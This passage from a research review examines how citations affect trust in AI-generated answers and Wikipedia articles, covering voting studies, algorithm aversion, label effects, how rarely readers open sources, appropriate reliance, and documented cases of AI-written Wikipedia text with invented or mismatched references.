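### Search Arena, where irrelevant citations did as well as supporting ones

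Between March and May 2025, Miroyan and colleagues collected 12,652 votes on answers from 13 AI models. The number of citations had a coefficient of 0.209, which means an answer one standard deviation ahead in citations had a 55% chance of winning the vote. Length had a larger coefficient of 0.334.

The researchers downloaded more than 20,000 of the pages cited in about 780 conversations. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, to split the answers into claims and classify each cited page as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. The number of irrelevant citations was associated with winning the vote almost as strongly as the number of supporting ones, with coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29. Both correspond to about a 57% chance of winning. Contradicting citations had no significant association with the vote.

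Miroyan and colleagues take this as a sign that the mere presence of citations may influence people. That is plausible, and it fits with the two randomised experiments. But the same pattern could appear if people ignored citations and preferred longer answers, which have room for more claims and so for more citations of both kinds. The researchers don't mention a control for length in this part of the analysis, although length had a larger coefficient than either kind of citation.

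The information a web search adds may also win votes, regardless of the citations. In a separate test, the researchers compared an AI model with a version of itself that could search the web, and hid that version's citations. People showed no clear preference overall, but on factual questions they preferred the version that could search (p = 0.012). Since they couldn't see any sources, they were presumably responding to better information.

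The labels are another weakness. The instructions to Gemini defined an irrelevant citation as one where the claim was "completely irrelevant" to the page. They had no category for a page on the right subject that lacks the fact in question, which is a common way for a citation to fail. Among the citations Gemini labeled irrelevant, the researchers found some that were only loosely related and some where the claim differed subtly from the source. Voters would have had to read closely to notice these problems.

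The kind of source also mattered. With the number of citations held constant, answers that cited blogs, social media or technical sites such as Stack Overflow did slightly better (coefficients from 0.057 to 0.073), while those that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse (−0.071). The researchers suggest that Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question or not recent enough. The results fit poorly with Wikipedia's own rules on reliable sources, which treat most blogs and social media posts as weak evidence.

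### Researchers preferred citations that supported the claim

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SciArena*, built a similar website for questions about scientific literature and got a different result. They collected more than 20,000 votes, initially from 102 researchers who had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and had an hour of training. When a second expert in a related field judged the same pair of answers, the two experts agreed 82% of the time.

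OpenAI's o4-mini judged whether the citations supported the text. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.155, and irrelevant or contradictory ones had a coefficient of −0.154. Between two equally strong AI models, an answer one standard deviation ahead on supporting citations would win about 54% of votes, while the same lead on irrelevant or contradictory citations would win about 46%. The total number of citations hardly mattered, with a coefficient of 0.039.

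Hou and colleagues' larger dataset consists of SciArena votes, excluding ties. Besides the 1.8-point advantage for more varied sources, they found that an answer with one standard deviation more citations was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win. They controlled for length, how much each answer contained that the other didn't, the average age of the cited papers, and differences between AI models, subjects and types of question. They didn't measure whether the citations supported the claims, so their result neither confirms nor contradicts that part of Zhao and colleagues' analysis.

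They also examined 169 comparisons from another collection, ResearchQA, where the judges had doctorates or were working towards them. Answers again did better when their sources were more varied (by 11.7 points) and worse when they had more citations (by 6.5 points). Answers also did worse, by 10.1 points, when the citation numbers in the text didn't match the reference list, for example because a number had no entry. As with the orange highlighting, people could see this fault without opening a source.

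| Result | Type of evidence |
|---|---|
| Citations raised trust by about 0.4 points out of 10 (Ding and colleagues) | Randomised |
| Random citations beat none (Ding and colleagues) | Randomised groups, but no direct test on all answers |
| Links raised trust by 0.09 points on a scale from 1 to 7 (Li and Aral) | Randomised |
| One bad link made no significant difference (Li and Aral) | Randomised |
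| Supporting and irrelevant citations both went with winning (Miroyan and colleagues) | Correlation |
| Supporting citations went with winning, irrelevant or contradicting ones with losing (Zhao and colleagues) | Correlation |
| More citations went with losing, more varied sources with winning (Hou and colleagues) | Correlation |

### Why the results differ

Researchers disagree about how the number of citations affects preference mostly because they held different things constant. Zhao and colleagues found that answers with more citations had an advantage of about 1 percentage point. Hou and colleagues found a disadvantage of 3.5 points in many of the same votes, so the voters and the task can't explain the difference.

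Hou and colleagues measured variety with Shannon entropy:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …),

where p₁ is the share of an answer's citations that go to the first source, p₂ the share that go to the second, and so on. An answer that cites one paper six times has an entropy of 0. If it cites three papers twice each, the entropy is 1.58, and if it cites six papers once each, it is 2.58. An answer that cites the same three papers four times each also scores 1.58, although it has twice as many citations as the answer that cites them twice.

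When variety is held constant, "more citations" largely means citing the same papers again. People may like seeing another source but tire of seeing the same one repeatedly. Miroyan and colleagues seem to have counted cited sources, which is closer to what Hou and colleagues call variety. Both measures had positive coefficients, so the studies are compatible on this point.

The disagreement about irrelevant citations is harder to explain. A missing control for length could have raised both Search Arena coefficients, and might be why the one for irrelevant citations was positive. But if it raised both by about the same amount, it wouldn't explain why the gap between them was 0.02 in Search Arena and 0.31 in SciArena.

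Some of the difference may be noise. With only about 780 conversations, the margin of error on the Search Arena gap is at least 0.2, so the true gap could be much larger than 0.02. Mistakes by the language model that labelled the citations would also shrink the measured gap, because each group would contain some citations that belonged in the other. Zhao and colleagues put irrelevant and contradicting citations in a single category, which would make the gap they found larger if researchers particularly dislike contradictions.

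Access to the sources explains little of the difference between the Search Arena and SciArena results, since people could click on the citations in Search Arena and SciArena voters had access to the cited papers. But SciArena voters may have learned more from the citations at a glance. The citations appeared as names and years, such as "Wei et al. 2023", so a researcher in the field might recognise a paper and know that it was about something else. A reader can tell much less from a bare number or an unfamiliar web address.

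Expertise therefore seems likely to be part of the explanation. Li and Aral's finding that links had less effect on people with a college degree is consistent with this, though having a degree doesn't mean knowing the literature on a question. The SciArena voters also had training and had agreed to evaluate answers carefully, while anyone could vote in Search Arena.

The tasks also differed. Both answers in a SciArena contest drew on the same 30 excerpts from papers, so an AI model couldn't win by finding more material, and using the excerpts correctly mattered more. In Search Arena, each AI model did its own search, and only 19% of the questions asked for a simple fact. Even within Search Arena, the number of citations was most strongly associated with the vote on questions that asked for analysis, and had no significant association when people wanted practical instructions. Because both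 the voters and the tasks differed between the two studies, comparing them can't show which difference mattered more.

A randomised experiment could test whether readers' trust depends on citations supporting the claims. Researchers could show specialists and other readers the same text with the same number of citations, but in one version replace some of the supporting sources with pages on the right subject that lack the fact. If only the specialists trusted the altered version less, Wikipedia would need editors who know the subject to catch bad suggested citations, because other readers would trust the article just as much with them.

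## Whether it matters that people know a machine chose the source

The people who compared sources in the tests of SIDE and of Fetahu and colleagues' system didn't know which source a machine had proposed. Their choices show which source they preferred, but not whether they trusted a machine to choose sources or whether they would have chosen differently if they had known.

An editor using such a tool nearly always knows which source the machine chose, because the original citation is already in the article. A developer could shuffle the two and hide their origin, as SIDE's demo did, but the editor could find out by opening the article. Secrecy would also be unpopular. English Wikipedia recently banned unreviewed output from language models, and one of the main complaints in the discussion beforehand was the work of detecting undeclared use, according to Bayer and Bri in *LLMs and NPOV, 20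 years of user blocks, Esperanto and Volapük Wikipedias*.

Once an editor saves a suggested citation, it looks like any other, so readers can't tell that a machine chose the source. If knowing this affects anyone, it will mostly be editors deciding whether to accept the citation.

### Losing confidence after seeing mistakes

Algorithm aversion is people's tendency to avoid an algorithm even when it performs better than a person. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) traced this tendency to seeing the algorithm make mistakes, based on five studies with 2,367 participants in total.

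In the first study, 361 people and a statistical model used the same application data to predict how well business students had done. Some participants saw the model's forecasts for 15 students alongside the true results, some made their own 15 forecasts and saw how accurate they were, some did both, and the rest did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's next ten forecasts or their own.

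The model was more accurate than people in every study. People's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's on the student task, and 90% to 97% larger on the task of ranking US states by airline passengers. Yet in all four studies that varied what people saw, those who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. Of the people who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% had seen the model outperform the human, but this group was among the least likely to choose the model.

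People were more forgiving of their own forecasts than of the model's. In the first study, people's confidence in the model averaged 3.04 out of 5 if they had seen no forecasts and 2.49 if they had seen only the model's. Their confidence in their own forecasts averaged 2.70 if they had seen none and 2.47 if they had seen only their own, a difference that could be due to chance.

An editor would soon see a citation tool make mistakes, since users of SIDE's demo chose its suggestion only 26% of the time. But Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had to accept or reject ten forecasts in advance, while an editor can read each suggested source before deciding. Editors who lost confidence in the tool would be more likely to stop using it, and so miss its good suggestions, than to start choosing worse sources from the pairs it showed them.

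### Trusting algorithms before seeing any mistakes

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the opposite tendency when people knew nothing about past performance. They asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, gave them all the same advice of 163 pounds, one pound below the true weight, and let them guess again. Some read that the advice came from an algorithm, and others read that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged those guesses.

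The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess).

The weight a person gives to advice is 0 if they ignore it and 1 if they adopt it completely. On average, people gave a weight of 0.45 to advice from the algorithm and 0.30 to advice from other people. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds and was advised 163 would move to 152 if the advice came from the algorithm and 149 if it came from other people. The gap was similar when people predicted the chart positions of songs (0.37 and 0.21) or whether one stranger would be attracted to another (0.38 and 0.26). The researchers also asked 119 academics to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and on average the academics expected people to favour the human advice.

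The two papers are compatible. Logg and colleagues point out that people in the earlier studies who hadn't yet seen any forecasts either preferred the model or were indifferent. A new citation tool might therefore start with editors' goodwill and lose it as they see its mistakes.

Editors may start with less goodwill toward algorithms than crowd workers do, though. In another of Logg and colleagues' experiments, 88% of people chose an algorithm's estimate over another participant's, but only 66% chose it over their own. An editor who had added the original citation would be in a similar position to people choosing between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Logg and colleagues also tested 70 national security professionals, who gave little weight to advice from any source. When the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than those of ordinary participants.

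### The average effect across many experiments

*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 results from experiments with 76,142 people. On average, people responded slightly less favourably to AI than to the alternative, by 0.21 standard deviations. If responses are normally distributed, a random person judging the AI would give a lower rating than a random person judging the alternative about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. The gap was smaller in more realistic experiments and close to zero in the most recent years, especially for judgments of competence.

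A second meta-analysis, *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), uses 163 studies to try to predict when people will prefer AI. According to MIT Sloan's summary of it, *Why our minds sometimes say no — even when AI is right* (2025), people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than a human and the decision doesn't need to take account of them as individuals. Finding a source for a sentence about a bridge isn't personal, so if this is right, editors' attitudes would depend on how good they think the tool is.

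The finer distinctions in these reviews may not be reliable. Zehnle and colleagues found that people responded most negatively to robots and other physical forms of AI, whereas the second review found that people were more likely to favour AI when it had a physical form.

### What happens when only the label changes

No published experiment appears to have labelled the same citation "suggested by AI" for some people and "suggested by an editor" for others. The nearest evidence comes from studies of other kinds of text.

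*Seeing Like an AI* is the closest in subject, but it hid the origin of the edits, so it can't show the effect of a label. Its 147 crowd workers judged GPT-4's rewrites of biased sentences more neutral than the editors' about 70% of the time. They also judged GPT-4's version more fluent in 65% of choices when it had only rewritten the sentence, and in 57% when it had criticised the sentence first. In a pilot study that allowed ties, people rated the edits equally neutral 21% of the time, but still chose GPT-4's as more neutral more often than the editors'.

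After the main test, the researchers asked the workers to guess how often other participants had considered the AI's edit more neutral. The average guess was 58%, and three-quarters of the workers guessed above 50%. So most of them didn't assume that an AI's edit would be worse, though this is weak evidence of how they would have reacted to a label.

Li and Aral varied what people believed by telling 814 participants that AI had written a set of search answers and another 842 that it hadn't. Both groups read the same text, without links. People who thought the answers came from ordinary search trusted them more, but only by 0.043 points on the 1-to-7 scale, about half the effect of adding links. The paper's abstract presents this as lower trust in AI search. The difference was significant in the regression but not in the researchers' reshuffling test (p = 0.272), so the evidence for a general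 difference in trust is weak.

The difference in people's willingness to share the answers with a friend was larger, at 0.141 points, and remained statistically significant under reshuffling (p = 0.024). But the answers described as ordinary search also appeared in the format of Google's older search results, so the layout could have contributed to the difference.

*The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) uses a design closer to what a test of citations would need. The researchers took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one short story in many styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. They asked 556 people which of two passages better matched a given style. One group saw no labels, another saw true labels, and a third saw swapped labels. Thirteen AI models did the same task.

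| Labels | People who chose GPT-4's text | AI models' choices of GPT-4's text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| True | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

True labels turned a small preference for GPT-4's text into a roughly even split. Preferences shifted by about 7 percentage points in each of the two labelled groups, in opposite directions. If labels had the same effect on citations, the 60% preference for SIDE's suggestions would fall to about 53%. The labels also named Queneau, a celebrated author, which may have added to the effect. The researchers repeated the test with neutral labels and found a similar bias, but only in AI models. The models reacted to labels much more strongly than people did, so anyone using models to judge citations should hide where each source came from.

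Labelling material as human or AI may matter most when the material is poor. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, asked 505 people to rate the logic of 32 comments on news stories, half of which contained a fallacy. Each group saw comments from the same collection, labelled as human, labelled as AI, or unlabelled. On a scale from 1 to 5, the faulty comments scored 3.35 when labelled as human, 2.53 when labelled as AI, and 2.40 with no label. The label made little difference to ratings of the sound comments.

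The human label therefore seems to have made people more lenient, while the AI label left them about as strict as they were without one. People who saw comments labelled as human, or as human with AI help, also finished about three minutes sooner on average. Li and Aral's results fit this pattern to some extent. Thinking an answer came from AI significantly lowered people's trust in only one of their nine answers, the inaccurate one on inflation. But with nine separate tests at the 5% level, there is about a 37% chance of at least one false positive.

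If the same thing happens with citations, people could keep a bad source because they know an editor chose it. Blind tests hide who chose each source, so they could overstate how readily editors would replace weak citations in practice.

A label can also change what people think of a source without changing what they do. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a research survey, describes a study in which people rated an adviser as less competent after learning that it was an AI, but were just as willing to use its advice. But in another study it covers, people were more willing to act on a language model's legal advice than on a lawyer's only when they didn't know which was which. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) cites a field experiment in which a chatbot sold as well as professional sales staff, but sold less when it disclosed that it was a machine.

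Most of these labels identify who wrote the text, but with a suggested citation, a journalist or historian usually wrote the source and the machine only found it. This is closer to Logg and colleagues' experiments, where people were more receptive to an algorithm. But those participants received only a number, whereas an editor can read the source, which should weaken any effect of the label in either direction. The present evidence doesn't show whether "suggested by AI" would make editors more or less likely to choose a source.

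### An experiment that would answer the question

Researchers could test whether it matters that people know a machine chose the source by showing the same pairs of original and suggested citations to three groups. One group would see no labels, one would see correct labels for which citation the AI suggested, and one would see those labels swapped. Everyone could read both sources in full and accept both or neither. The difference between the groups with correct and swapped labels would show how much the labels matter, and the group without labels would provide the baseline.

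For comparing two groups, the number of judgments needed in each is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the suggestion's expected shares in the two groups. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. Detecting a shift from 50% to 60% takes about 385 independent judgments per group, or 1,155 for all three. A drop like the one Haverals and Martin found between no labels and true labels would take about 690 per group, but the larger gap between true and swapped labels would take only about 200. These numbers count only decisive judgments.

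Judgments from the same person would not be independent, because some people will be consistently warier of AI than others. If each person judged ten pairs and answers from the same person had a correlation of 0.1, the study would need 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many judgments, or about 730 per group, which would take 74 people. It is easy to recruit that many crowd workers, but SIDE's demo had attracted only 43 logged-in users by the time of the preprint.

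The researchers should also establish beforehand which sources support their claims, because an average could hide an important effect. If the AI label led people to reject more bad suggestions and accept more good ones, their choices would improve, but the overall share of suggestions they chose might not change.

Swapping the labels deceives participants, so researchers should run the test away from live articles and explain the deception afterwards. For some questions, they could avoid deception by using sources that both an editor and the AI chose. SIDE ranked the editor's own source first for 48% of its test citations, so "chosen by an editor" and "chosen by AI" are both true of those sources. Researchers could show each label to a different group of people and ask how well the source supports the claim.

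A second round could test for algorithm aversion. After ten pairs, the researchers would tell half the participants how often the machine's suggestions and the editors' citations had supported the claims, then give everyone ten more pairs. If the informed half began to reject good suggestions more often than the others, even though the machine had outperformed the editors, they would be making the mistake Dietvorst and colleagues found.

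## How often people check a source, and what makes them do it

Opening a source is the surest way to check whether it supports a claim, but few people do it. Wikipedia readers almost never open a source, people using AI systems open one for a minority of answers, and some researchers admit to citing papers they haven't read in full.

### Wikipedia's readers

Piccardi, Redi and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia*, recorded how readers of English Wikipedia used citations over four weeks in March and April 2019. They excluded bots, logged-in users and anyone who had edited. On pages with at least one linked reference, readers clicked on a reference in 0.29% of page views. The rate was 0.56% on desktop computers and 0.13% on phones. In 1.4% of page views, readers held the mouse over a footnote number for more than a second, which displays the source's details.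 Of the 24 million web addresses cited in articles, 93% got no clicks during the four weeks.

At these rates, a bad citation can go unnoticed for a long time. An article with 1,000 views a month and 30 linked references would get about three visits a month that include a click. If readers spread their clicks evenly, each reference would get a click about once every ten months.

Many of these clicks probably came from readers looking for more information rather than checking a claim. Readers clicked on references in 0.68% of views of short articles but only 0.27% of views of comparable long ones. Piccardi and colleagues followed 120,000 articles that had grown over about six months and found that readers clicked less once an article was substantially longer. References about births, deaths and marriages were especially popular. The researchers conclude that people mostly open a source when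 the article doesn't tell them enough. Someone who opens an obituary to learn more about a singer might happen to notice that it gives a different birth date from the article.

How often people check a source also depends on the subject. *Reader engagement with medical content on Wikipedia* (Maggio, Steinberg and colleagues, 2020) found that readers of medical pages held the mouse over links 69% more often per page view than readers of other pages, and clicked footnote numbers 49% more often, but clicked external links 35.5% less often. They seem to have cared more about where the information came from, but not to have wanted to leave Wikipedia to read the source.

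Wikipedia has so many readers that even a low click rate produces many clicks. According to *On the Value of Wikipedia as a Gateway to the Web* (2021), readers of the English edition clicked through to other websites 43 million times in one month, and about a third of those clicks were on cited references. All these measurements predate AI chatbots and search summaries, which may have changed who visits Wikipedia and why.

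### People reading AI answers

People in experiments check more often, partly because researchers have asked them to judge what they read. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, participants checked 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, or 9.8%. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 83 checked at least one. They saw only the web address, so they could tell that a source was a blog or a government site, but not whether it supported the claim.

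Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems, without mentioning the references. The students hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time on every system. The rates were highest on ChatGPT, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. The students' satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5. The exact rates are weak evidence because the study had only 12 participants and used AI systems from mid-2025. High satisfaction with little checking doesn't show that the students were wrong to skip the sources, since many answers may have been correct.

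Interviews give some idea of why people don't check sources. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 students use Microsoft's Copilot in a web browser. Most were satisfied just to see that an answer had citations. One student said they wouldn't open a cited website if the answer already contained the information they needed.

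Another student asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme and judged one of the cited websites reliable because of its address and its link to the National Health Service. The student realised that the website offered training in talking to people in distress only when the interviewer asked what it was about. The word "thyme" was part of a mnemonic on the site. The student began to wonder whether the answer was true, but still thought it sounded logical.

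People describe themselves as more careful than the low checking rates in the other studies suggest. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Only 39 said they never verified a chatbot's answers, 14 said they always did, and the other 947 were in between. The most common methods included searching online and looking at the AI's sources. These answers are consistent with the low rates, because a person who checks one answer in fifty can truthfully say they sometimes check.

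### Whether checking lowers trust

Participants in Ding and colleagues' study gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked. The paper's abstract describes this as a decrease in trust when people checked citations, but each person rated each answer only once, so there was no earlier rating to compare. People may have checked the answers they already doubted.

The researchers drew on the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them, and predicted that sceptical people would check sources more. So their regression used trust to predict checking.

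The same pattern could appear even if checking raised trust. Suppose people check only the one in ten answers they doubt, which they would rate 5 out of 10 before checking, and rate the rest 8. If checking raises their rating of the doubted answers to 6, those answers will still score two points lower than the rest.

*Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 researchers who had reviewed papers for conferences or journals. Those who considered citations more trustworthy reported checking more of them. Perhaps researchers who take citations seriously are more likely both to trust and to check them. The survey also differed from Ding and colleagues' study in asking about trust in citations generally, rather than trust in a particular answer.

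To measure how checking a source affects trust, researchers would have to choose at random who opens it. They should also report results separately for sources that support the claim and sources that don't, because trust ought to rise in the first case and fall in the second, and averaging them could hide both changes.

### People who write with citations

A writer who adds a citation has more reason to read the source than someone who comes across the citation. *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed researchers and received 94 valid responses, mostly from people in AI and computer security. Of the 75 who used AI tools, 13 (17%) had cited an AI-suggested paper without reading its full text, eight of them once or twice and five often.

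With so few respondents, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 10% to 27% even if they were a random sample of researchers. They weren't a random sample, because Xu and colleagues found them through social media and emails to 300 researchers. The 17% may also understate the habit among people who use AI to find sources, since 35 of the 75 said they didn't use it for citations. If all 13 were among the other 40, the share in that group would be about a third. But some of the 13 may have read the abstract, which is sometimes enough to confirm a simple claim.

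Xu and colleagues think the respondents may also have overstated how careful they are. Of the 75 AI users, 65 said they always looked up an AI's reference elsewhere, even if it appeared perfect, but 39 of all 94 respondents admitted pasting a reference entry from the internet without checking it. Looking up a reference shows only that the paper exists. When asked how often they verified that a cited paper contained the claim, 48 of 84 respondents said every time.

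Citing unread papers isn't new. In the same survey, 38 of 84 authors said they would cite a paper after reading only its abstract or title if they couldn't get the full text. Fang and colleagues mention a much older estimate that 80% of authors don't read the full text of the papers they cite. The survey therefore can't show that AI has made people less careful, though AI can supply them with unread papers faster.

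Fang and colleagues also asked what made citations hard to check. The most common answers were lack of time (178 of 203 people), difficulty finding the exact statement in the source (128) and mental effort (96). Sources they couldn't access were a problem for 82. When asked what tools they would like, 72 wanted help finding the passage that supports the claim. Only about 3% of the people invited ended up in the sample, so it may overrepresent reviewers who care about citations. Wikipedia's editors probably face similar obstacles.

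### When accepting a suggestion is the right choice

A tool that makes people warier isn't necessarily an improvement, because they may also reject good suggestions. Appropriate reliance means accepting suggestions when they are good and rejecting them when they are bad. There are four possible outcomes:

| | Person accepts it | Person rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion is good | Appropriate reliance (33) | Under-reliance (1) |
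| Suggestion is bad | Over-reliance (9) | Appropriate rejection (4) |

In a small study in June 2024, Kim and colleagues (2025, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*) watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT and recorded whether each person's final answer matched ChatGPT's first one. People accepted 33 of 34 right answers (97%), but also 9 of 13 wrong ones (69%), so almost all their mistakes came from over-reliance.

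To see why both rows matter, suppose an editor considers 100 suggested citations, 60 good and 40 bad. The editor first works without help, then with a general warning that the tool makes mistakes, and then with the relevant passage shown beside each claim.

| Invented example | Good suggestions accepted, of 60 | Bad suggestions accepted, of 40 | Right decisions, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 54 | 20 | 74 |
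| General warning | 42 | 14 | 68 |
| Passage beside the claim | 54 | 8 | 86 |

The warning reduces over-reliance, since the editor accepts six fewer bad citations. But the editor also rejects twelve more good ones and makes fewer right decisions overall. The warning is worthwhile only if accepting a bad citation does more than twice as much harm as rejecting a good one. The passage helps no matter how the editor weighs the two mistakes.

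The table doesn't record how people reached their decisions. An editor who accepted all 100 suggestions without reading them would get 60 right, and would get them all right if every suggestion happened to be good. Either way, the editor would be over-relying on the tool in the broader sense of not checking when the case requires it.

### What sources did to reliance on right and wrong answers

Kim and colleagues then ran a larger, preregistered experiment with 308 American adults in August 2024. Each person answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers. One question was whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question, participants saw an answer from an AI system called Theta, which was right half the time. The researchers randomly varied whether the answer came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither.

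| What people saw | Accepted when the AI was right | Accepted when the AI was wrong | People's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

When sources were added to a bare answer, people accepted right answers 6 percentage points more often and wrong ones 10 points less often. The rise for right answers could be chance, but the difference between the two effects is statistically significant (p = 0.002). Explanations made people accept both right and wrong answers more often.

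People accepted wrong answers so often because the researchers deliberately picked misleading questions, which fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right. The effects may therefore differ in size for ordinary questions.

Sources had limited benefit because most participants (189 of 308) never opened one. Another 45 opened one every time they could. Participants opened a source for 26% of the answers that had any. They did so about as often when the AI was right as when it was wrong, so they weren't singling out the answers that most needed checking.

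When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who saw sources but didn't open them and 19.5% for people who had none. When the AI was right, the figures were 81.7%, 74.8% and 72.7%. People who clicked did better in both cases, but they chose whether to click, so they may have been more careful people who would have done better anyway. Even after opening a source, people gave the wrong answer most of the time when the AI was wrong. Tasks in which people clicked took about twice as long, averaging 2.1 minutes compared with 1.1.

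These sources were also unusually helpful because they were real, relevant and mostly accurate, even below a wrong answer. People who opened one often found the information they needed to correct the AI. An editor who opens a suggested citation can likewise discover that it lacks the fact it is meant to support. But if the source repeats the article's mistake, as the newspaper with the misprinted lighthouse date did, reading it will only make the editor more confident that the article is right.

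### Labels, and evidence people can see without clicking

Reading a label takes much less effort than following a link. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, 5,151 American adults who used AI each saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about gardening, physics or medicine. Half the answers were wrong. One, for example, advised watering a snake plant every day. Some screenshots included a high- or low-confidence label, a percentage, or source icons, and others had none of these. The researchers assigned the confidence levels without regard to whether the answer was right.

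On average, people rated right answers 3.78 out of 5 for accuracy and wrong ones 3.63. Among those who saw some indication of confidence, high confidence raised the rating from 3.62 to 3.77, so an arbitrary label mattered about as much as whether the answer was true. Low confidence made people more doubtful of both right and wrong answers, with no significant difference in the effect. Such labels could help in a real system, where confidence should at least partly track accuracy.

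The source icons had no clear effect on perceived accuracy, but people saw them in a screenshot and couldn't open the sources. The experiment collected ratings and didn't require people to accept or reject anything, so it can't show how any of the labels would affect acceptance of right or wrong answers. Once the researchers revealed whether the answer was correct, the type of label no longer significantly affected trust.

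Highlighting doubtful text can have the same drawback as the invented warning. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier study in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an AI's answer made people accept fewer wrong answers but also reject more right ones.

Showing the evidence itself seems more promising, because people can judge it without leaving the page. Most of the eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred drop-down panels to pop-ups, and they liked seeing quotations from the source. The researchers also cite work on fact-checking in which people engaged more with sources when the evidence was in a drop-down panel. But more engagement may not lead to better decisions, and the researchers don't report how the panels affected people's acceptance of correct and incorrect verdicts.

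In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people often accepted an AI's wrong answer even when the accompanying explanation contradicted it. Three of the twelve wrong explanations contained such a contradiction. In one, the AI answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which is roughly half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with a contradictory explanation, compared with 83.3% of those with a consistent one. Differences between the questions could account for some of that gap, and none of the right answers had a contradictory explanation, so the effect on those is unknown.

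A tool like SIDE can display the passage it ranks as most relevant, so editors would not have to search the source for the exact statement, a task many of Fang and colleagues' reviewers found difficult. Editors would still have to compare the passage with every part of the claim, and open the source if the passage left any part unsupported.

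## How suggested references can damage an encyclopaedia, and what Wikipedia's editors have done

When an editor accepts a bad suggestion, the mistake can stay in the article for years because readers rarely open the sources. The suggested source might not exist, or it might exist but not contain the fact. It might support a false claim, be a poor substitute for a book the tool couldn't search, or be text that another machine wrote.

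Nearly all the documented cases on Wikipedia involve language models that wrote whole passages and supplied the citations. A tool like SIDE only looks for a source for a claim that a person has already written. The Wikipedia cases therefore show what each kind of damage looks like, but not how often a citation tool would cause it.

### Sources that do not exist

A language model that writes without searching produces references as it produces other text, by predicting likely words, so it can give a believable author, title and year for a work that doesn't exist. WikiProject AI Cleanup, a group of Wikipedia volunteers who have looked for AI-written text since December 2023, gives the example of an article called "Leninist historiography". A model wrote the whole article, and its listed sources were all invented works in Russian and Hungarian. Volunteers searched for them on Google and found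 nothing.

An editor who reads only English could easily have let that list pass. Wikipedia accepts books that only a few libraries hold, so a failed web search doesn't prove that a Hungarian book is imaginary.

Invented sources can even support an invented subject. In January 2023 somebody created an article about a place called Amberlihisar, and it passed Articles for Creation, where volunteers review drafts before publication. Editors didn't discover until December that the article was entirely fictional.

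A tool that retrieves a page before suggesting it should almost never cause this problem. SIDE could suggest only pages in its copy of the web, and when Amani and colleagues tested chatbots that search, only 1% to 2% of their citations had invented addresses. Software can also detect a web address that leads nowhere, though it can't check a printed book this way.

### Real sources that do not support the claim

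The best-known example from the cleanup project is the article on *Estola albosignata*, a species of beetle. It contained AI-written paragraphs that cited two real articles, one in German and one in French. Neither had anything to do with the beetle, and the French one was about a genus of crabs. The project's page still listed the case in October 2026, according to the Taiwanese news report *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026).

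A citation like this passes the checks that would expose an invented one, because the title turns up in a search and the link works. Somebody has to open the article, and in this case read some French, to find that it discusses crabs.

Current models seem to be better at finding relevant sources than at matching them to sentences. Sage Ross, the chief technology officer of Wiki Education and a long-time Wikipedia editor, said at a panel discussion in September 2026 that models often get the facts right and find relevant sources, but that AI "usually completely breaks down" when it has to match each claim with the source that supports it (Wiki Education, *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI*, 2026).

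This is partly good news for citation suggestion. An editor who wants to know where to look needs relevant sources and can match them to the claims, but has to actually do that matching.

Oliver Wunsch, who teaches art history at Boston College, told the same panel that he could always find some way in which his students' AI-flagged text failed Wikipedia's verifiability standard. However, one unsupported fact is enough for a text to fail in some way. Walden and colleagues found no support for about a quarter of the facts in Wikipedia biographies, so a determined reader could find faults in a lot of human writing too.

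### False claims that gain a good source

SIDE treats every claim as true and looks only for sources that support it. A tool like this can do harm even when its suggested source passes the usual test of supporting the claim, because the claim itself may be wrong.

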